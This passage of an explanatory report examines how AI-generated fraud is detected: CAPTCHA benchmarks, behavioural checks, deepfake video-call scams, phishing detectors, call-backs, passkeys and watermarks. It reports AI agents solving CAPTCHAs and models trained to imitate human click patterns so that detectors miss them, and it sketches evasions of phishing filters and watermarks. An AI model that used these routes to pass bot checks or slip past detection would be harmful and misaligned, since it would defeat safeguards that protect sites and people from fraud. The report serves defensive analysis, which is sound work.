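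Σ max[*r* × *p*(*x*), *f* × *q*(*x*)],

where the sum covers all possible images. If the generator is perfect, *q*(*x*) equals *p*(*x*) everywhere. The larger term then always belongs to whichever kind of image is more common, so the best detector can only give the same answer every time.

Suppose that half of all portraits are fake and that real and fake ones differ only in their earrings, which fail to match in 5% of real portraits and 40% of fakes. The best detector labels a portrait fake if the earrings don't match and real otherwise. It is right about 95% of the real portraits and 40% of the fakes, or 67.5% overall. If a better generator reduces the mismatch rate in fakes to 5%, the detector's accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing.

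The proof is correct, but it applies only to a perfect generator. If *p* and *q* differ at all, some detector can do better than guessing, as Aczel and colleagues state. They trained an image generator on each of 19 collections, including handwritten digits, medical scans and photographs of food, and then trained six kinds of detector on the results. The best kind, a network already trained to classify ordinary photographs, averaged between 93.8% and 100% on every collection, even though the images were only 32 by 32 pixels. When the researchers tried larger images of one collection, the fakes became easier to detect because the generator reproduced fine detail poorly.

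These tests favored the detectors, since each was trained on fakes from the same generator it was tested on. The generators were also small ones that the researchers had built themselves. The results are therefore little guide to how well a detector would work on fakes from an unfamiliar commercial model. Aczel and colleagues also did not track detectors and generators over time, so their prediction that detectors will eventually fail depends on the assumption that generators will keep getting closer to perfection.

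That assumption may not hold, because developers don't necessarily want *q* to equal *p*. Most real photographs are dull or badly lit, but people who use image generators generally want attractive pictures. This preference may partly explain the idealised look of GPT-5's portraits, and if so, a more capable model could still produce that look.

Fraudsters don't need a perfect generator, because they can choose the best of many images or send a small, blurred copy that has lost most of its fine detail. Where fakes are rare, a detector can become impractical long before its accuracy falls to 50%, because most of the pictures it flags will be real.

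## Puzzles and live-call tests meant to expose machines

Someone who sends a fake portrait can make ten and throw away the flawed ones. This doesn't work on a live video call or a registration page, where the tester can set a new task on the spot and choose one that machines are likely to get wrong, rather than wait for a mistake.

A test that provokes errors gives a result for everyone who takes it, whereas waiting for a spelling mistake misses the many phishing emails that contain none. The tester can also choose a task that nearly all people can do, measure in advance how many people fail it, and replace it when machines learn to pass. But honest users have to take the test too, and fraudsters can practise on it, much as spammers practised on their own Hotmail accounts.

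### The price of an account

The best-known test of this kind is the CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart"), a puzzle that a website shows to check whether a visitor is a person or a program. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the idea as economic. The task takes a person little effort but is expensive to automate, so the cost falls mainly on anyone who registers accounts at machine speed. Fraudsters often need accounts in bulk, for example to send spam or claim a promotion many times.

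If each attempt at a CAPTCHA costs a fraudster *c* and the fraudster's program passes a share *p* of its attempts, an account costs *c*/*p* on average. At one cent per attempt, an account costs $1 when the pass rate is 1%, and two cents if a better model raises the rate to 50%. If an account is worth ten cents to the fraudster, a pass rate of 10% is enough to break even, so a CAPTCHA can stop being useful long before machines do as well as people.

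The test works only if people can do something that machines can't, and passing it doesn't show that someone is honest. A fraudster can pay people to solve the puzzles, and scam compounds already have plenty of workers. An honest customer who uses an AI assistant to shop may fail.

### From warped letters to invisible scores

Luis von Ahn and colleagues set out the idea behind CAPTCHAs in a 2003 paper subtitled "Using Hard AI Problems for Security". Early CAPTCHAs showed distorted text because software that could read a clean printed page had trouble with warped letters. These tests were vulnerable from the start. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the early attacks to a paper on breaking a visual CAPTCHA that Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik also published in 2003.

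Microsoft's researchers found that as they warped single letters more strongly, people's accuracy at reading them fell faster than computers'. Designers also tried making it harder for software to find where one letter ended and the next began. In 2008, Jeff Yan and Ahmad Salah El Ahmad published a low-cost attack on one of Microsoft's CAPTCHAs.

In 2014, Google reported that machines could read even its hardest distorted text. It introduced a version of its reCAPTCHA service that asked many visitors only to tick a box and used their behaviour to judge whether they were human. Visitors who seemed suspicious still got a puzzle, often a grid of photographs to search for traffic lights or crosswalks. According to the technical blog ice-ice-bear (2026), Google shut down the original text version in April 2018 and that October launched a version that gives each visit a score between 0 and 1. Google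 Cloud now lists user behaviour, device information, IP addresses and past interactions among the signals it uses. Google thus moved from looking for errors on a test to looking at other signals, which don't depend on what a machine can read.

Many sites kept using puzzles. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) compared people with bots (automated programs) on several kinds of puzzle. People were right 50% to 85% of the time and bots 85% to 100%, mostly above 96%. The bots were also much faster, except on Google's picture puzzles, which took people 18 seconds on average and bots 17.5.

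The human figures may be somewhat too low, because for distorted text the researchers measured how often people's answers agreed and, for the 50% result, treated capital and small letters as different. But if people really do fail more often than bots, a wrong answer is slight evidence that the visitor is human.

### How AI agents do on existing puzzles

The bots in such comparisons are usually programs built for one kind of puzzle. AI agents are more flexible because they look at a web page, decide what to do, and click or type like any other visitor. Their users don't have to write a new program whenever a site changes its puzzle.

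In 2025, AI agents were still fairly bad at solving CAPTCHAs. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo et al., 2025) tested them on 225 puzzles of 20 types. People solved 93.3%, and the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%. The benchmark left out distorted text because even simple models could already read it.

A year later, Liu and colleagues tried newer models on similar puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every animal-selection puzzle, and models solved 80% to 90% of those based on a bingo-like grid. In June 2026, Song, Su and colleagues reported in *HLL* that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90.0% across ten puzzle types. Four of the five leading models in that test read all the distorted text correctly, and the fifth read almost 98%.

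The same model can do much worse under slightly different conditions. Opus 4.6 averaged 79.2% when Song and colleagues surrounded the puzzles with irrelevant page content, and 62.0% on harder versions of five puzzle types. Agents often recognised the right target but clicked or dragged imprecisely, so some failures had little to do with vision.

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three models on Google's reCAPTCHA demonstration page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got through in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. Each trial allowed several attempts, so the success rate on a single puzzle was lower. GPT-5 spent so long reconsidering its answers that many puzzles expired. On puzzles where one object spread across several squares, no model succeeded more than 2% of the time.

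Three of the Roundtable researchers then took part in a larger study, *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026). It used the same three models and included the same kind of puzzle, in which one object spans several squares, but this time the models' accuracy didn't differ significantly from people's. The agents worked on the researchers' own pages and received a screenshot before each action, which may have prevented the timeouts. That setup doesn't explain why the models stopped having trouble with the edges of objects, but the new puzzles may have been easier.

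Reports about the newest models also conflict. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) quotes a press account of a restricted Claude model that couldn't decide which shape in a set was different and kept rechecking the same pictures until the puzzle expired. Schneier had also seen unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra had solved all 48 levels of a CAPTCHA-themed game. A reader of the blog who had worked in biology for years got stuck on level 4, which asks for vegetables.

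| Test | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Luo et al., 20 puzzle types, 2025 | 93.3% | 40.0% (best) |
| Song and colleagues, ten puzzle types, 2026 | | 90.0% (best) |
| Liu and colleagues, 27 new puzzle types, 2026 | 98.8% | 5.9% (best) |

### Puzzles designed around new weaknesses

The last row of the table comes from puzzles that Liu and colleagues designed to defeat current agents. Some require the visitor to combine information from several moments, for example to recognise a shape visible only while it moves. Others involve counting holes or following a path through a tangle. Most come from a program that can produce unlimited new examples, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

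People needed 31 seconds on average. The size of the gap is partly a result of how the researchers chose the puzzles. They kept a puzzle type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a trial set and people solved more than 90%. This is a reasonable way to select puzzles, but it means that the 5.9% reflects the weak spots of models from around the end of 2025, which later models may not share.

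Liu and colleagues also argue that attacks would be prohibitively expensive, because GPT-5.2 cost $3,122 to run in their test, or more than $100 for each puzzle it solved. But Gemini 3 Flash solved 3.2% of the puzzles for a total of $6.50. Each success therefore cost between 40 cents and $1.50, depending on whether that total covers all 519 puzzles or only the smaller set of 135. This is too much for many kinds of spam, but not for an account that can be used to steal thousands of dollars. Limiting attempts would be a better defence, since the model would fail about 30 times for every success.

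*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked for a longer-lasting weakness, using pictures whose parts form a hidden whole, such as an animal made of keyboard characters or a word concealed in a landscape. GPT-5.1 recognised 45% of the animals made of characters, while the newer GPT-5.5 recognised less than 1%. The newer model also did worse on average across all twelve kinds of picture.

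The researchers turned some of these pictures into a trial CAPTCHA with 16 puzzles. Visitors had to select exactly the squares that contained the hidden figure. Seven people got 74 of 112 answers right (66%), and three models got 10 of 48 right (21%). Both samples are small, and none of the models was among the strongest available when the paper appeared in November 2026.

Despite the gap of 45 percentage points, a site would have to allow more than one try, because people got a third of their answers wrong. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 registrations, 900 from people and 100 from programs. It assumes that the result of each try is independent of the others.

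| Tries allowed | People shut out | Programs let in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 305 | 21 |
| 3 | 35 | 50 |
| 5 | 4 | 69 |

If the site allows one try, it turns away almost four people for every program it stops, while allowing five tries hardly bothers people but admits most of the programs. A site can be strict only if its puzzle is nearly effortless for people, and machines have tended to learn such puzzles.

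### Watching how a visitor solves the puzzle

A site can also record how a visitor arrives at the answer. Song and colleagues tried this on eight of their ten puzzle types, counting an answer only if the clicks and drags looked like a plausible way of solving the puzzle. Opus 4.6's score fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model under these rules, fell from 71.3% to 45.0%. The researchers wrote their own checks, which were simpler than a large company's. Before using such checks, a site would also need to know how many people fail them.

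Rmus and colleagues compared 97 people with 150 runs by AI agents on 30 short tasks, including CAPTCHAs and classic psychology experiments. On 13 tasks, the agents' results didn't differ significantly from people's. The researchers then trained a program to tell the two groups apart by how they worked, using features such as the order of clicks or changes in strategy after a loss. Its average AUC on those 13 tasks was 0.88, meaning that it would pick out the agent from a random person and a random agent 88% of the time. A program given only the results scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

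An AUC of 0.88 is less impressive for a website that must avoid rejecting many customers. If the scores of people and agents followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly rejected 1% of people would catch only about 25% of agents. Combining several tasks would catch more agents, but each task takes up to a minute.

An unusual order of clicks is closer to a style trace than to a mistake, since the answer is correct, so a more capable model might keep it. But developers can deliberately train it away, and Rmus and colleagues tested how far that could go. They measured the difference between models and people in standard deviations, averaged over many features of behaviour in three tasks. The difference was between 1.07 and 1.65 for ordinary leading models, and 0.44 for Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on more than ten million human decisions. It fell to 0.22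 for models that Rmus and colleagues trained directly on the features being measured.

This advantage mostly disappeared when the same models faced a task they hadn't trained on, where the difference rose to 0.66. A site that often changes its tasks might therefore keep detecting such models for a while. Most of the researchers work for a company that sells human verification, but the training experiment is as much evidence against their product idea as for it.

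### Requests on a live video call

Fraud on video calls raises the same problem with more money at stake. In early 2024, Hong Kong police said they were investigating a fraud of about US$25 million. *Generating and Detecting Deepfakes* (Daukantas, 2025) describes how this type of scam works. A finance worker joins a video call with several company officials, and the chief financial officer asks the worker to transfer money to a particular account. The worker makes the payment and then learns that everyone else on the call was fake.

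Daukantas doesn't explain how the fraudsters produced the fake participants. They could have prepared the video in advance, as Hany Farid and Matyas Bohacek did in a demonstration with CNN, where they cloned a news anchor's voice from online clips and altered a video of the anchor so that the mouth matched an invented script. Or a person could have sat in front of a camera while software replaced their face during the call.

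Almost any unexpected request exposes a prepared video, however realistic it looks, because the recording can't respond. In a meeting with several participants, though, most can stay silent without seeming odd, and a junior employee is unlikely to ask the chief financial officer to wave as a test.

A live face swap does respond, so the request has to cause a visible error. Two common suggestions rely on different weaknesses:

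- **Turning the head to the side.** Software that has learned a face mainly from frontal photographs has little information about its profile. It also has to follow points such as the corners of the eyes, and half of them disappear as the head turns. The new face may then slip, blur or briefly give way to the real one.
- **Passing a hand in front of the face.** The software has to work out which parts of the picture belong to the hand and leave them alone. If it gets this wrong, it paints the new face over the fingers or distorts both.

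A smooth head turn is now poor evidence that a face is real. Daukantas reports that face-swapping programs use three-dimensional modelling, so the source pictures no longer have to show the same pose. The hand test may last longer, because a model of the face doesn't show where a hand is. But developers could train the software on videos of people touching their faces, just as they can train a generator on video to make it blink.

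Honest calls can fail these tests too. A weak connection blurs any fast movement, and background-blurring software in ordinary video meetings sometimes cuts off fingers. Suppose that half of all live fakes break up visibly and that 5% of honest calls do too. A visible break then multiplies the odds of a fake by ten, but a clean picture only cuts them roughly in half, which shouldn't reassure someone about to transfer millions. If software improves until only 5% of fakes break up visibly, the test no longer helps the worker tell them from honest calls.

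Some identity checks already automate such requests. They look for blinking, nodding and other signs that the camera is filming a living person rather than a mask or a screen. These checks were partly meant to catch people holding up a photograph, but a face swap can nod because it follows the movements of the person behind it.

Tests that rely on seeing the caller's hand don't work over the telephone. Asking the caller to say an unexpected sentence would defeat a recording, but software that turns text into a cloned voice can say any sentence. Typing the sentence may cause a suspicious pause, though software that changes a speaker's voice directly removes the need to type.

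### Secrets and telephones

Another kind of test relies on information the fraudster doesn't have. Two relatives or colleagues can agree on a word in advance and ask for it when a call seems strange. If they choose the word at random from a list of 5,000, a stranger has one chance in 5,000 of guessing it on the first try, even with a perfect copy of the voice.

A shared secret word only works if it is actually secret. The name of a pet or last summer's holiday may be online, where an AI model can find it. A fraudster can also trick someone into revealing the word, perhaps by first calling the real chief financial officer and pretending to be the finance worker. People also forget words they never use. Strangers can't have agreed on a word in advance, so a shared secret, like calling back on a known number, is more useful for checking a familiar person than a new customer.

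Websites mostly deal with new customers, so Google has turned to hardware. Zhen (2026), in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, announced a test in which the site displays a QR code during suspicious visits. heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles* gives the example of a risky order, where the customer has to scan the code with a smartphone to continue. Google released a preview on 24 July 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes*.

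Google calls the test "AI-resistant", and better image recognition doesn't help a program that has no phone. But a successful scan shows only that a suitable phone was present. Friendly Captcha's *Google Cloud Fraud Defense* points out that someone can aim a phone's camera at the screen and automate the rest. Friendly Captcha sells a competing product, but the objection is sound. Despite the label, Google claims only that the test makes automated fraud too expensive to be worthwhile.

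Whether a phone check deters fraudsters depends on how many accounts one phone can confirm. If a used phone costs $50 and Google accepts it for five accounts, each account costs the fraudster $10. If Google accepts it for 1,000, each costs five cents, and the check is no better than a weak puzzle. Google sets the limit, and a new AI model doesn't change it. In this respect the phone resembles the spammers' banks. A strict limit would cause trouble for families or libraries that share a device.

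### The cost to honest users

If a puzzle takes 31 seconds, a million honest visitors spend about 8,600 hours on it in total. Some give up, and a shop loses their orders. Sites can reduce this burden by testing only suspicious visitors, as Google does, but much of the detection then depends on signals from outside the puzzle, which can be unfair, as blocklists sometimes are.

Hardware checks also exclude people. VPNCentral's *Google reCAPTCHA QR Checks Could Lock Out De-Googled Android Users* reports that an Android phone needs a recent version of Google Play Services, a package of Google software, to pass the QR check. People who have removed Google's software from their phones, or who have no smartphone, may fail. Friendly Captcha adds that tying a check to a particular device could make it easier to track someone from site to site.

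Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may disproportionately burden some disabled users, and they suggest offering alternatives that use other senses. But their own 27 puzzle types are all visual, so the 98.8% success rate doesn't apply to blind visitors, who couldn't solve them. An audio alternative would help, but fraudsters could choose it too, so the site would be only as well protected as the easier of the two tests.

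Tests that examine how someone clicks could be unfair in ways that are harder to notice. A person with a tremor may drag a puzzle piece along an unusual path, and someone who uses a keyboard instead of a mouse may produce no path at all. If the program's standard for human behaviour came only from people who used a mouse without difficulty, it may classify these visitors as machines, and they would have no wrong answer to correct. On video calls, some people can't turn their head or raise a hand when asked. Giving an agreed word is easier for most people, but someone who can't speak needs a way to type it, and someone with memory problems may need to keep it written down.

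## Account history, message purpose and independent checks

A secret word works however good a cloned voice becomes, because it doesn't depend on the machine making a mistake. Neither does checking an account's age or a link's destination, or calling a number the victim already knew. These checks therefore seem likely to remain useful even if errors in the content disappear. But a fraudster can buy an old account, and an employee in a hurry can skip the phone call.

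### What an account's history reveals

Katyal tested how well a program could recognise automated Twitter accounts without reading their posts. Reviewers had labelled 1,387 of the accounts as human and 1,045 as automated. The program used 24 features of each account, which fall into five groups:

- **Rates over the account's life**, such as posts or new followers per day.
- **Follower numbers**, including how many accounts it followed for each follower it had.
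- **Completeness of the profile**, such as a location, a picture of the owner's choice or a verified badge.
- **Structure of the name**, for example how many digits it contained.
- **Posts compared with likes**, because some automated accounts post constantly but rarely like anything.

A second program used 12 features of the content, such as the length of the profile description and the number of links in one sample post. The table compares the two programs by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

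| Features | AUC | Automated accounts caught | Human accounts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.830 | 68% | 13.0% |
| History | 0.977 | 88% | 3.4% |
| Both | 0.981 | 90% | 2.2% |

If 1% of a platform's accounts were automated, about 21% of the accounts the history program flagged would be automated, compared with 5% for the content program. Using content and history together worked only slightly better than using history alone.

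The comparison puts content at a disadvantage, because the program used only one post per account and measured little more than surface features of the text. The human accounts were also unusual. About 46% had a verified badge, which Twitter then gave mainly to prominent people, compared with about 1% of the automated accounts. Prominent people are easier to tell from bots than new users, who are the people a platform is most likely to flag by mistake.

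Katyal tested whether account history would still identify automated accounts if their posts looked more like human ones. Katyal altered the posts to have about as many links, hashtags and mentions as human posts, and removed runs of capital letters. The content program's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. When Katyal replaced that program's measurements with values typical of human accounts, its AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. The history program's AUC stayed at 0.981 throughout.

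This result was almost inevitable, because neither change affected anything the history program measured. The experiment doesn't show how well the program would work against fraudsters who fake a history, and it didn't use a language model for the rewriting.

A new account would need more than six and a half years to reach the average age of the human accounts. Fraudsters can avoid the wait by buying or stealing an old account. A stolen account comes with its owner's entire history, so its age and follower numbers count in the thief's favour. Katyal suggests looking instead for sudden changes, such as six years of posts about a hobby followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages, but didn't test this.

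Bank accounts have the same weakness. A money mule is someone who lets criminals pass stolen money through their account, sometimes without understanding the purpose of the transfers. The account may be ten years old and receive a normal salary, so a bank that checks only its age and its owner's identity will find nothing wrong.

The verified badge, by contrast, lost value because the platform, now called X, began selling verification in late 2022 to anyone willing to pay. Katyal's data, from 2017 and 2018, predate that change. An outside signal like this doesn't become less reliable as models improve, but a company can ruin it with one policy change.

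Guerra and colleagues ran old spam filters on years of newer spam. Nobody could do a similar test here, because there was no public collection of recent accounts known to be run by language models. The AUC of 0.977 was therefore measured on accounts from before ChatGPT, and the argument that it will stay that high is mostly about cost.

### Contradictions inside a phishing email

A phisher can reword a message freely but still has to claim a false identity and get the victim to do something. In *PhishSigma++*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a detector around this constraint. Their example is an invented email from the "HarborView IT Service Desk", which warns an employee that a HarborView Capital mailbox will be restricted unless the employee confirms its settings before the day's cutoff. The link appears to lead to the company's own site but goes to account-review-mail.malicious,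 the domain the email came from.

The detector processes such an email in four steps:

1. It collects up to 40 types of item, including the sender's domain, the visible and real link addresses, brand names, and words that express urgency or ask for login details.
2. It compares the items in pairs. Five measures each give a score from 0 to 1: whether the two are identical, whether one contains the other, how long a run of characters they share, how many words they share, and how similar they are in length. The highest of the five becomes the pair's score.
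3. It keeps the scores that proved most useful on labelled emails. A search procedure tries many combinations and gradually moves towards the ones that classify best.
4. It adds up the remaining scores, each with its own weight, and flags the email if the total is high enough.

In the HarborView email, the brand doesn't match the sender's domain, the visible address doesn't match the real one, and a deadline pressures the reader to click the link. Honest companies also set deadlines and sometimes send mail through another firm's domain, so none of these signs would be conclusive alone.

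Two of the scores reported for this example seem inconsistent with the described method. Shang and colleagues give the brand and the sender's domain a score of about 0.05, low enough to indicate a mismatch. But "HarborView Capital" has 18 characters and the domain has 29, so the length measure alone gives 18/29, or 0.62. The detector is supposed to keep the highest score, so the result should be at least 0.62. They also report 0.18 for the sender's domain and the link's domain, which are identical in the printed email and should score 1. The software may treat the items differently from the description. If it doesn't, two unrelated names can look like a good match merely because they are about equally long.

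Shang and colleagues tested the detector on 29,142 emails, half of them malicious. They then padded the malicious ones with text from legitimate emails. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 means no missed attacks and no false flags.

| Share of the text that was padding | None | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishSigma++ | 0.968 | 0.964 | 0.958 |
| SpamBayes, a word-based spam filter | 0.967 | 0.330 | 0.024 |
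| A word-based filter retrained on the padded emails | 0.869 | 0.793 | 0.496 |

The comparison with SpamBayes is unfair because the researchers retrained PhishSigma++ on the padded emails but didn't retrain SpamBayes. The filter in the bottom row was also retrained and still lost much of its accuracy, so retraining can't fully explain why PhishSigma++ did better. But only the malicious emails contained padding, so a retrained detector could have learned to treat traces of it as a sign of an attack.

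This does measure durability, but only against one crude change that left every sender and link unchanged. A phisher who knew about the detector could label the link "Verify mailbox" instead of showing a false address, or register a domain with "harborview" in it. Shang and colleagues leave such attacks for future work. Their detector also relies heavily on links, so it would have less to compare in an email that only asks a supplier's customer to pay into a new bank account.

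The contradictions contributed less than the design suggests. A version that only counted which types of item appeared scored 0.937, and comparing the items for contradictions raised this by 0.030.

False positives depended strongly on where the honest mail came from. The detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest emails from Enron, 11% of those from the SpamAssassin project, and about 2.6% overall. If real mail resembled this mixture, then in a million messages containing 1,000 frauds, the detector would catch about 960 frauds and wrongly flag about 26,000 honest messages.

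Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, gave similar information to a general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Given only the subject and text of 23,100 emails, it mistook 33 phishing emails for honest ones and 398 honest emails for phishing. When the sender, links and attachment names were added, those errors fell to 13 and 215. However, the researchers had used a model to invent most of these details. They told it to use lookalike or made-up domains for phishing but allowed real ones for honest mail, so the extra details were bound to help.

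The same details reduced the share of spam the model caught from 29% to 25%, and it misclassified most of the rest as legitimate mail. When spam is unwanted advertising that a company sends under its own name, there is no false identity to detect.

### From spotting mistakes to calling back

Official advice on phishing has slowly moved away from the content of the message. CISA (2021), the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed misspelling and poor grammar among the signs of phishing. CISA's *Avoid Phishing Scams with Three Simple Tips* (2023) advised readers who thought a suspicious message might be real to call the sender at a known number. A later CISA page, *Recognize and Report Phishing*, says bad grammar "used to be" a common sign and recommends confirming the message through another channel.

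Stop! Think Fraud, a British government campaign, still lists spelling mistakes as a sign of phishing, but notes that phishing has become more sophisticated. It then tells readers to break off contact. Report Fraud, the British police's reporting service, adds that they should check directly with the organisation the message appears to come from.

The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) says that AI-generated content is often hard to identify and advises people to find the supposed caller's number independently and call it. In tension with this, it also tells them to look for distorted hands, unrealistic jewellery and wrong shadows, a list the FBI repeated in July 2026. Such a list can do harm if a reader finds none of the flaws in a video and takes that as proof that it is real.

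Heaton (2026), in *Stop training staff to spot the fake*, reports that the research firm Gartner similarly recommended that companies make verification normal for important requests instead of teaching employees to recognise fakes. In Gartner's survey of 297 senior security leaders, 41% had seen at least one incident with fake audio on a call to staff in the previous 12 months, and 36% had seen one with fake video. Kobie (2026), in *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*, reported the same survey under a headline that still advertised the "tell-tale signs".

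*Deepfake Voice Calls* (Sreedharan, 2026) sets out a procedure for companies. Anyone who receives a request for money hangs up and calls back on a number from the company's own directory. Large payments also require a code phrase agreed in advance, and two people must approve every transfer. The FBI similarly recommends that families agree on a secret word. The table shows what a criminal would need to get past each check and how the check can fail.

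| Check | What the criminal needs besides a convincing fake | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a known number | Control of the real person's phone line | The criminal has taken over the number or had the directory changed |
| Second approver | A way to deceive two people | The second person relies on the first one's word |
| Code word | The word | Somebody reveals it, or the family forgets it and carries on regardless |

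None of these failures depends on the quality of the fake. The most common problem may be that people skip the check. Suppose that call-backs let through 1% of fraudulent requests, that staff skip them in 30% of urgent cases, and that every unchecked request succeeds. About 31% of the frauds in urgent cases then succeed. Making the call-backs flawless would reduce this only to 30%, but if staff skipped only 5% of the checks, it would fall to about 6%. If employees skip call-backs because their director gets angry about them, a detector can't solve that problem.

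The channel used for checking also has to be independent of the one the message came through. If a criminal has taken over a friend's messaging account, asking "is that really you?" in the same chat only reaches the criminal. The FBI warns that impersonators ask for login codes to take over accounts in this way. Looking up a company's number can also lead to an impostor. CISA suggests searching for the company's website, while the FBI tells people to type the address of its complaint site directly and avoid sponsored search results, which are often imitations. The fake Davines shop appeared as a sponsored result.

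Calling back on a known number can't help people who have dealt only with a scammer from the start. For example, someone who has chatted for weeks with a supposed investment adviser would reach the scammer at the number they know.

The argument for call-backs is convincing, but neither CISA nor the FBI gives figures in these guides on how many frauds call-backs stop. According to the FBI, business email compromise cost the victims who reported it $3 billion in 2025, but we can't tell from that total how many of them had skipped a check, how many had followed a procedure that failed, or how many attempts a phone call prevented.

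### Logins that don't work on a fake site

Some sign-in methods check the domain automatically, so nobody can skip this step out of haste. A password manager stores each password with the site's domain and, according to the IT company Serverman, fills it in only on that exact domain. It would not fill in anything on the fake HarborView page, but an employee who thought the program was broken could still copy the password by hand.

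A passkey leaves the victim with nothing to type into a fake site or read out over the phone. When someone sets one up for a site, their phone or computer creates a pair of linked codes, keeps one secret and gives the site the other. At each login, the site sends a random number, and the device signs it with the secret code. The browser also gives the device the site's domain. A fake site has a different domain, so the device has no passkey for it.

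A code sent by text message offers much less protection, because a victim can enter it on a fake site, which passes it to the real one within seconds. Cybertec Security's *Why Phishing Is Still the #1 Cyber Threat in 2026* adds that criminals can intercept text messages or have the victim's number transferred to their own SIM card.

Passkeys require an exact domain match, so a lookalike domain fails like any other wrong address. PhishSigma++ has to estimate similarity, which a phisher can manipulate. This difference is a strong reason to expect passkeys to remain effective, though it is based on their design rather than on a record of attacks over time.

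Criminals can still bypass secure logins. If a company's helpdesk resets access for anyone who sounds like an employee, a criminal can get in with a cloned voice. Sreedharan therefore applies the call-back rule and the second approver to resets as well. A secure login also doesn't protect a customer who signs in to the real bank and sends money to a fraudster.

### Marks that developers add on purpose

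Developers can also mark AI output to make it easier to recognise. The mark wouldn't depend on a model's mistakes or habits, and output from a better model could carry it just as well. There are two main kinds of mark.

**Signed metadata** is a note attached to a file, stating which program made or edited it. A digital signature shows whether anyone has since changed the note. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that Claude will attach such notes to images and other supported files using C2PA, an open standard that some cameras also follow. The note is separate from the picture, so a screenshot does not include it.

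**A watermark** is a pattern in the content. A language model often has several equally good next words and picks one at random. Anthropic's method, a version of one Google DeepMind published in 2024, uses a secret key and the preceding words to determine the pick. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices fit it.

A watermark is easier to detect in a longer text. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model always chooses between two equally good words, and the key gives each a 0 or a 1, as if by tossing a coin. The model picks a word with a 1 if there is one, which happens 75% of the time. In text written without the key, only about 50% of the words would have a 1. Over 20 choices, watermarked text contains 15 ones on average, but about 2% of ordinary texts also reach 15 by chance. Over 200 choices, the average rises to 150, which ordinary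 text practically never reaches.

Scam messages are often too short for watermarking. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted the EU's code of practice on marking said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts, for which the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Anthropic says that proofreading may leave too few of the model's own words to detect a watermark, and that a complete rewrite removes it. Emails that attackers only correct or vary with AI might therefore carry little or no watermark. Translations do carry one, because the model chooses every word.

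The European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to add machine-readable marks since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026). Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake has to disclose it. Exceptions include correcting spelling and grammar. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and providers that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The law firm Cobalt notes that content in circulation before 2 August doesn't need a mark.

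A missing mark is therefore only weak evidence that a picture is real. The picture may be older than the duty to mark it, or it may have lost its mark before it arrived. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 61% of test uploads with standard AI marks received a label, and the platforms commonly removed the marks. The platforms had labelled 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in the sample. If that rate held generally and no real videos were labelled, a missing label would reduce the odds that a video is a deepfake by only a third. The audit came before the new duties took full effect, so the rates may since have improved.

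The presence of a mark is better evidence than its absence, but it shows only that AI was involved. Anthropic's watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited, and an honest exporter's translated invoice would carry the same mark as a scammer's. A mark on the video of the dead crabs, though, would have shown that AI was involved without Gao having to count the males and females.

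Fraudsters can also choose a generator that adds no mark. Someone who runs a published model on their own computer can switch the marking off, and a duty to disclose deepfakes won't deter someone who is already committing fraud. If fraudsters move to unmarked models while honest people stay with the large companies' products, marks will become more common in honest material than in fraud, the reverse of what happened at first with SenderID.
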